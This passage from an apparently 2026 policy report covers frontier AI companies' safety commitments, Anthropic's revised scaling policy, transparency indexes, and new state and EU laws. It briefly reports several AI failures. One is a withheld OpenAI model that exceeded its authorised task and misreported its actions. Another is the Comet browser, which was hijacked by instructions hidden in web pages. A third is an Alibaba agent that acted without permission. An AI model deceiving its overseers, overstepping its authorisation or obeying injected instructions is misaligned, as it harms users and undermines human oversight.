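Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This is the most important of the later changes, because until then Anthropic's management could largely decide whether such a review took place. In May, version 3.3 redefined the higher weapons threshold. A model now reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

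In version 3.4, published on 8 July, Anthropic specified that a model does not cross the research threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It also promised to disclose every redaction in the public version of a Risk Report, at least in general terms.

Four months later, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the announcement from a document that the company filed on 10 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. That assessment is compatible with the decision, which was about where the company's research was heading rather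 than about a single model.

Anthropic's old policy would have required much stronger security for a model that sped up research this much, and a pause if the company could not provide it. In the same case, the new policy mainly commits the company to research projects, closer monitoring of its own AI development and more outside review.

### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company repeated this point in June 2026, arguing that a pause would slow AI development only if several well-resourced developers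 agreed on when it would start and end and who would oversee it.

Anthropic's chief executive believes the company would also lose influence over its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this pressure works best when Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in. He also objects that a company that leads to raise standards speeds up the race.

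A second argument is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a high threshold, because admitting it could have forced the company to pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing a junior researcher's work. But it also said that the threshold was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like".

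The November announcement fits the honesty argument, because Anthropic said the threshold had been met before any single model had clearly reached it. However, Anthropic was selling shares at the time, and US law penalises companies for misleading investors, which alone gave it a strong reason to be candid.

The argument about rivals is plausible for a company in the middle of the field but weaker for a leader, whose pause would slow the frontier at least until others caught up. Anthropic accepts this reasoning in its first competitor commitment. It also wrote in February that a careful company had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind careless rivals, and it kept that sentence in July. This means it withdrew the promise to pause before the situation that was supposed to make the promise unworkable had arisen.

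### Objections and GovAI's verdict

Many critics cared less about the new policy than about what people had believed about the old one. Mowshowitz cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong and says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company. In an earlier online exchange, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had dismissed a critic's doubts about this, saying the conditions for a pause were "very clear". People relied partly on such assurances when deciding whether to work for Anthropic or support it.

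Habryka and Mowshowitz nevertheless agree that Anthropic should not pause merely because it once promised to. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks the company should never have published it. Mowshowitz would rather Anthropic break a promise openly than quietly rewrite it just before a release. Both complain that the company benefited from a promise it was not going to keep, which makes its next promise less credible. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the company had misjudged how favourable conditions for policy and coordination would be by 2026. He argued that the new commitments still had some force because outsiders could verify more of them.

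Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund feared that these companies would also weaken their promises, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. OpenAI, however, moved towards stricter rules later in the year. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier training run before continuing it. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

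Williams and Freund also object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. Version 3.0 required an outside review only for significantly redacted reports on highly capable models. The trust's new power to request a review partly answers this objection, as do the reviews that METR had already carried out even though the policy didn't require them.

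Their verdict is mixed. At first they disliked the change, mainly because dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have warned governments in a way that a long report cannot. They became more positive after comparing Anthropic's options. The company could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or it could have used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate the additional risk. They preferred the third option of dropping the promise openly and offering more transparency in return.

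They were also less worried than others because they had never thought a pause likely. They valued the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before release, and noted that Anthropic had not weakened any existing safeguard. But they thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. In their view, whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

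### How other frameworks allow for competitors

Anthropic made its safeguards depend on competitors. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also taken competitors into account in the frameworks they published in early 2025.

| Company | What can change its safeguards | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards | OpenAI must confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |
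| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar measures | None stated |
| Meta, February 2025 | No separate clause, but a model reaches the top level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Not applicable |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of the three. It requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, so the company cannot simply copy the least careful developer, and to announce the change publicly. One weakness is that OpenAI would judge for itself whether its safeguards were better and whether the overall risk had risen.

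Google DeepMind recommended some of its safety measures for the whole industry, saying they do little good if only one company follows them. It added that whether it adopted them itself might depend on what other companies did. Anthropic took much the same approach a year later and drew far more criticism, probably because it had originally promised more.

Meta's framework makes the comparison with competitors less obvious. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the top risk level if it could not reduce the risk, but a model reached that level only if it would "uniquely" enable an attack. A competitor's release that made the same attack possible could therefore keep a Meta model below the top level, even if Meta's model had not changed. OpenAI would have to announce a comparable adjustment, whereas Meta's would be part of an ordinary risk assessment.

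### Cases in which a company paid a price

In the same week that it published version 3.0, Anthropic refused to change its terms for the US military. The Defense Department had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025 and now wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It lost the contract, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours. The government then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label was potentially more damaging than losing the contract because it could drive away other customers that work with the military.

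Anthropic thus gave up a promise about future models while accepting severe consequences to keep restrictions on current ones. Both commitments were in writing, but the restrictions were precise and applied to a product already in use, and the other party was openly demanding that Anthropic remove them. The promise to pause depended on uncertain tests that the company ran itself. Mowshowitz draws a similar lesson from the dispute, and is more hopeful that a developer will take a stand when an issue arises than that it will keep a promise to take one later.

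OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra depended more on judgement. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), one evaluation tested whether the model stayed within its authorised task, and the other tested how it reported its actions.

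Neither fault falls under the three dangers for which OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets thresholds, so a company that did only what the framework required could have released the model. OpenAI applied a higher standard, but outsiders do not know exactly what that standard was or how far the model fell short.

It is also uncertain how much OpenAI lost. It lost a planned release and whatever it had spent on the model, but it launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That month, the company acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

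Anthropic had also used its discretion in April, when it withheld Mythos from the public because the model was skilled at finding security flaws. Its policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and version 3.0 had removed an earlier commitment to keep assessing them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic therefore held back models in 2026 because of dangers for which their frameworks did not require it. Written thresholds cover only the dangers that companies foresaw, so companies also need the freedom to act on others, although that freedom also lets them go ahead when they should stop.

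On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step more broadly, as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

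Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not seem to see the delay as a serious loss. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost, but it gives little support to the idea that even a short pause would ruin a company.

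The delay partly contradicts critics who expected Anthropic never to slow down after dropping its promise. Mowshowitz had said in April that he would publicly admit error if the company paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks may be too short to count. The original policy would have required Anthropic to name the missing safeguards and put them in place before continuing. This time it chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself whether it has made enough progress. Outsiders also cannot check when training would otherwise have begun.

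Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve later models. Amodei wants the whole industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The wait Anthropic is trying out on its own is roughly a fifth as long. Version 3.0 similarly set modest measures for the company and ambitious ones for the industry.

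OpenAI also wants common rules. In June it argued that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

### Pressure from staff

Employees are among the few people who can see how a company uses its discretion, and in 2026 many of them wanted an outside check on it. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. Even people who could delay a model at their own company therefore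 thought that such decisions should not depend on one company alone.

Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers at Anthropic broke with the company in the months before its stock market debut in November, and that some accused it of pushing the industry towards AI that improves itself. One of them, Jacob Coxon, spoke at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The company announced its training delay less than two weeks later. The criticism may have influenced the decision, although Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September.

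Staff can act as a check on a company only if they have the same information it does. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy entitled all employees with regular clearance to read the complete Risk Reports, and Anthropic expected them to object if the public version left out too much. Since July, the policy has required Anthropic to show the complete reports to only 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share across a fast-growing company.

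## Which companies adopted the practices and which did not

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had each adopted most of the practices in some form. xAI had adopted fewer, and Mistral and the leading Chinese developers had adopted almost none that outsiders could see. The table is based mainly on evidence the Future of Life Institute collected on nine developers up to 3 June.

| Company | System card with tests for severe risks | Outside testing before release | Bounty for model faults | Labels on AI media | Safety framework |
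|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | None found | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes, but thin | Not stated | No | None found | Yes |
| Alibaba | None found | None found | None found | Required by law | None found |
| DeepSeek | None found | None found | None found | Required by law | None found |
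| Z.ai | None found | No | None found | Required by law | None found |
| Mistral | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |

"Partly" means that a bounty covers some security, privacy or abuse problems but not ordinary jailbreaks. Chinese law requires labels, so the three Chinese entries for labels are not evidence of voluntary adoption. Anthropic mainly sells text and code, so it has few images or recordings to label.

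Beyond the companies in the table, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and Nvidia have also published safety frameworks, bringing the total to 12. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. It found many commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had kept them. It adds that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. A "yes" in the last column therefore doesn't show that a company's framework would constrain it.

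### Transparency scores from 2023 to 2025

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of companies, scoring 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power; 30 concern the model itself, including tests of its risks; and 36 concern its use and the company's policies. Two researchers scored each indicator separately. The companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

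The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025 (given as 40 in the paper's abstract). Some companies' scores rose while others fell.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
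| xAI | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |
| Midjourney | Not scored | Not scored | 14 |

One passage in the paper lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but the figures in the table fit the overall average and the reported changes since 2024.

The fall from 58 to 40.7 is between scores that are not directly comparable, because only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the rest were revised. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

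The 2025 edition was also the first to include Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which all scored below average. Among the eight companies in the table with scores for both years, the average fell from 53 to 47, about a third of the headline drop.

Companies also put less effort into the index. In 2024 all 14 wrote their own reports, often adding information they had never published. In 2025 only seven did, and the researchers compiled the other six reports from public sources. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for the rest. Part of this gap probably reflects a real difference in transparency, because the companies that wrote reports also scored higher, 4.6 points to 3.5, on six indicators that depend on things that are public by nature, such as released weights or a log of changes.

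The best evidence that some companies became less open is that they withheld information they had previously disclosed in answer to the same questions. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 but named no source in 2025. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta still named the type of chip it used but no longer said how many. The fall in Mistral's score is harder to interpret because the researchers assessed an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

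The index is only partly about safety, but a few of its indicators cover practices similar to those in this report. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Seven disclosed the thresholds at which they would consider a risk too high.

Eight companies described how they protected their model weights from theft. That is a higher share than Wang and colleagues found among the White House signatories, and Wan and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to disclosures that companies made specifically for the index.

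### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring safety. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. They did not use fixed weights, and not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six. The two areas closest to the practices in this report are safety frameworks and risk assessment, which includes system cards, outside testing and bounties.

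| Company | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C, the grade that fits the cut-offs for the other companies.

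Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta had expanded its testing and published a fuller framework. xAI's low overall grade is partly due to matters other than the practices covered here, such as reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. xAI still did better in risk assessment and safety frameworks than Z.ai and Alibaba, which finished above it overall.

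Some indicators reflect the institute's own aims as an advocacy group. A company gains credit for supporting AI safety laws and for endorsing a call, organised by the institute, to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Companies also gain credit for answering the institute's survey. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer it, so they lost that credit and the chance to describe unpublished work. All three companies that received an F are among these four.

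The ranking is more reliable than the grades. Whether Anthropic gets a C+ or a B depends on how strict the experts are, but a stricter panel would probably lower every company's marks. The large gap between the top three companies and the bottom three also matches what they have published. Small differences mean little, especially the hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba.

The two indexes differ most in what they give credit for. Anthropic ranked first in the institute's index but earned at most three of the transparency index's 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model. IBM earned all 34, but the institute did not grade it. xAI and Mistral placed near the bottom of both indexes.

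### Products built on other companies' models

Most businesses that sell AI products do not train the models inside them, and the practices have spread much less among these businesses. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents included chat assistants, browsers and office automation software. Most of those not made by the leading developers or by Chinese companies relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

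The researchers looked for public information on each agent up to the end of 2025.

| Published information | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Bug bounty or other programme for reporting flaws | 18 |
| Safety or trust framework | 15 |
| Any information on outside testing | 7 |
| Any internal safety results | 5 |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 |

Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information on outside testing. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, and all four were made by companies that also train the models. Programmes for reporting flaws were the most common practice, probably because software companies already had them for ordinary security bugs.

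The system card for a model such as GPT or Claude does not cover what another company adds when it builds an agent on that model. The company can point customers to the card, and repeating all of the developer's tests would be wasteful, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its memory and the actions it can take without asking. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* quotes Staufer's complaint that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model. Only four of the 13 agents that the article lists at the highest levels of autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself.

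Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, performs tasks for users without stopping for approval at each step. In 2025 security researchers found that instructions hidden in a web page could make it carry out an attacker's commands. Perplexity had published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no outside testing. Users could not have learned from a model card for the underlying model whether Comet could resist a malicious page.

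Responsibility is even more divided in office software. HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, lets customers set up their own agents on OpenAI's models, which those customers cannot inspect. HubSpot, in turn, cannot foresee every use of the agents. The company holds security certifications and hired a firm to try to break into the product, but it did not publish the methods or results. For office agents, 66% of the safety information that the researchers looked for was missing, compared with 60% for browsers and 44% for chat assistants.

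The researchers did not test the agents, so these figures measure only what the companies disclosed. They gave the companies four weeks to correct any errors, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

### Chinese developers' commitments and reports

Indexes written in English could easily miss safety work by Chinese companies. To avoid this, Chinese speakers searched for or checked the evidence for both the transparency index and the agent index, but little turned up. Of the five agents in the agent index from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's came with a published safety framework. The Future of Life Institute found no framework from Z.ai, but the two findings may be compatible, because the agent index counted general policies on responsible AI, while the institute looked for a plan for managing severe risks.

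In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Seoul signatory Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed safety commitments from a domestic industry alliance. These public commitments included red-teaming their models and being open about what the models could and could not do. They resemble the White House pledge, but there appears to be no comparable public study of whether the companies kept them.

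Some companies have also published safety results. In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek added a safety report to its paper on the model in the journal *Nature*. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute credited Alibaba with disclosing more than other Chinese companies about its models' tendency to misbehave, and thought it had properly handled an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

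Chinese models can also do well on safety tests run by outsiders. On Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which mostly measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 0.98, slightly above GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 0.80 and Mistral's Large 3 scored 0.67. Alibaba evidently did substantial safety training, regardless of what it published. But the benchmark cannot show whether the company tested for help with biological weapons or for behaviour that could escape human control.

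Chinese companies report much of their safety work to the government rather than the public. Developers must register their algorithms and assess the security of their services before release. Regulators can impose heavy fines or suspend a service. They also use supposedly voluntary technical standards to judge whether a company has obeyed the law, so these standards can have more force than a voluntary pledge in the United States. The Future of Life Institute suggests these rules may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer promises of their own.

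China had no binding national rule that explicitly covered the most severe risks when the institute collected its evidence. Assessments required by law are therefore a poor substitute for the tests missing from system cards, unless companies went beyond the legal requirements.

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has published a second version of its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which developers could use as a model for their own. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which cites documents from Alibaba Cloud and several American companies, concludes that corporate safety work is moving from principles and voluntary commitments towards specific requirements for testing and release. This general trend does not show that any particular Chinese company now tests for severe risks, and there is little public evidence of such tests.

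### Why adoption is uneven

Nationality explains less of the difference in adoption than the first table suggests. American companies averaged 43 points in the 2025 transparency index and the other four companies averaged 35.5, but without IBM the American average drops to 36.5. American companies had both the highest and lowest scores. South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates have published safety frameworks, while the American company xAI lacks several practices that its domestic rivals have adopted.

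Mistral is the clearest sign that a promise and strict regulation may not be enough to make a company adopt these practices. It is based in the EU and signed both the Seoul commitments and all of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, yet the institute found no safety framework or outside testing at the company. This evidence predates the start of EU enforcement, so it does not show that the law failed. Signatories of the code scored 11 points higher than other companies in the transparency index, but Wan and colleagues think the code was too new to have caused the difference.

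A developer that releases a model's weights cannot enforce safeguards on other people's copies, so it has less reason to pay people to report jailbreaks but more reason to test the model before release. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral released the weights of their flagship models, and none published tests for severe risks. OpenAI had outsiders review its tests for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so releasing weights does not prevent careful testing.

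Open developers disclosed more than closed ones, averaging 50 points on the transparency index compared with 35. But among open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged about 80, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30. Releasing a model's weights reveals its structure, but not where its training data came from or which risks its developer tested for.

Whether a company sells mainly to businesses seems to explain more of the variation in transparency. The four companies that did averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for companies that served both businesses and consumers. IBM advertises its models partly by warning that some other models are trained on pirated data, so disclosing its own sources helps it sell.

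Amazon's score of only 39 weakens this explanation, because Amazon also sold its model mainly to businesses. One company that declined to take part in the index argued that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies focused on business customers. Office agents also had the largest gaps in safety information. IBM itself scored only 53% in the study of the White House promises. Business customers may therefore encourage companies to disclose data sources and obtain security certificates without creating much demand for tests of severe risks.

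A company's size makes little difference to its transparency. The six established technology companies averaged 41 points and the seven startups 40, though the gap widens to about nine points if xAI counts as a startup. The size of the model may matter more. IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million and Writer at $7 million to $8 million, far below the cost of a frontier model, so both had less to lose by revealing how they trained their models. Anthropic, by contrast, called the information proprietary for 27 indicators, and Google argued that figures on computing power could help competitors work out its methods.

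For safety testing, scale seems to have the opposite effect. The developers with the most capable models have more dangers to test for, more money for testing, and more attention from officials and journalists. This fits the four companies at the top of the first table, but xAI and Alibaba also have large resources and have adopted fewer of the practices, so being able to pay for the work does not by itself give a company a reason to do it.

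Wan and colleagues attribute much of the remaining variation to each company's own choices. On many topics, one company disclosed almost everything and another disclosed nothing, although they faced similar pressures. This explanation is plausible, but "choice" can become a label for any variation that the other explanations don't account for.

Meta's record offers some evidence that leadership affects whether a company adopts these practices. Its transparency score halved in 2025, when it published no technical report for Llama 4. After the leadership of its AI work changed, Meta published a much fuller report on Muse Spark, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noticed a change in the company's attitude. But Meta also stopped releasing the weights of its flagship model, and California's law on safety frameworks had taken effect, so it is impossible to say how much the new leaders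 contributed.

Leaders' public statements are a poor guide to their companies' practices. Mistral's leaders have consistently played down the severe risks of advanced AI, which fits the company's record. Elon Musk has warned about those risks for years and supported a California safety bill in 2024 that most of the industry opposed, but reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

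## When voluntary practices became legal duties

Governments wrote some of the five practices into law almost unchanged and left others largely to the companies. By late 2026, California required large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, and several governments required labels on AI-generated media.

| Practice | Legal duty and start date | What companies still decide |
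|---|---|---|
| System cards | California, 1 January 2026; New York and Illinois, 1 January 2027; EU, 2 August 2025, mainly as documents for the regulator | Much of the testing and the level of detail |
| External testing | EU, through a code of practice; Illinois, a yearly compliance audit from 1 January 2028 | In the United States, whether outsiders test a model at all |
| Bug bounties | None | Everything |
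| Labels on AI media | China, 1 September 2025; California, 2 August 2026; EU, 2 August 2026 for new systems and 2 December 2026 for older ones | In California and the EU, much of the technical method |
| Safety frameworks | California, 1 January 2026; New York, 1 January 2027; Illinois, 1 January 2028; EU, through a code of practice | Where to set the thresholds |

### State laws on frameworks and system cards

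California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its heaviest duties apply to developers of these models that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

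These large developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework on catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model escaping control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds (which the company chooses itself), safeguards, the security of model weights and the company's own use of its models.

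The requirement that a company "comply with" its own framework is the biggest change from a pledge. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law), although only the state's attorney general can sue. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

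SB 53 also lets a company change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore would not have stopped Anthropic from withdrawing its pause commitment in February 2026, even if that commitment had been in the required framework.

A company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A system card with this information is enough. If Grok 4 came out today and met the law's thresholds, xAI could face a penalty for publishing its card six weeks late. A thin card published on time would be harder to challenge, because the law sets no minimum amount of testing.

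Some of the duties had little voluntary precedent. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request. These developers must also avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments cut the maximum penalties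 by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must register with the state and share the cost of its oversight. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle each subject in their frameworks, whereas California requires them to describe only how they "approach" it, so a vague framework could be harder to defend in New York. The state opened registration in November 2026, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit the same month, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

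Federal action could still displace these laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

### Outside testing and the Illinois audit

Neither California nor New York requires a developer to let outsiders test its models. The developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its report on each model must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company could comply by reporting that none were involved. Even that would be more informative than xAI's card for Grok 4.1, which did not mention whether outsiders had tested the model.

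Bug bounties are optional. California requires developers to give the public a way to contact them, but an email address would probably be enough, and developers don't have to pay for reports.

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). Legislators removed this requirement before they passed the bill.

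Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, sets registration, framework and audit requirements for large developers. It passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The registration requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements follow a year later.

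The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out how the audit works:

1. The developer hires an auditor with access to expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read it on site and may restrict note-taking.
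3. The auditor reports whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements, including its own framework. The report must explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

Illinois will require an audit of every large developer and give the auditor a legal right to the necessary documents, which goes beyond existing practice. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage reports by agreement with the company, and Anthropic's yearly outside check of its procedures is required only by its own policy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification.

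However, the auditor checks compliance rather than safety, so a company that perfectly followed a weak framework could receive a clean report. Qualified auditors may also be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns much of its income from testing a developer's models could also audit that developer.

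### The EU's rules for models

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models well below the frontier. Since 2 August 2025, companies that release new models have had to publish a summary of the training data, and most must also keep technical documentation for the regulator. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, poses "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

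The European Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is far more than any of the three states can demand for a single violation. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

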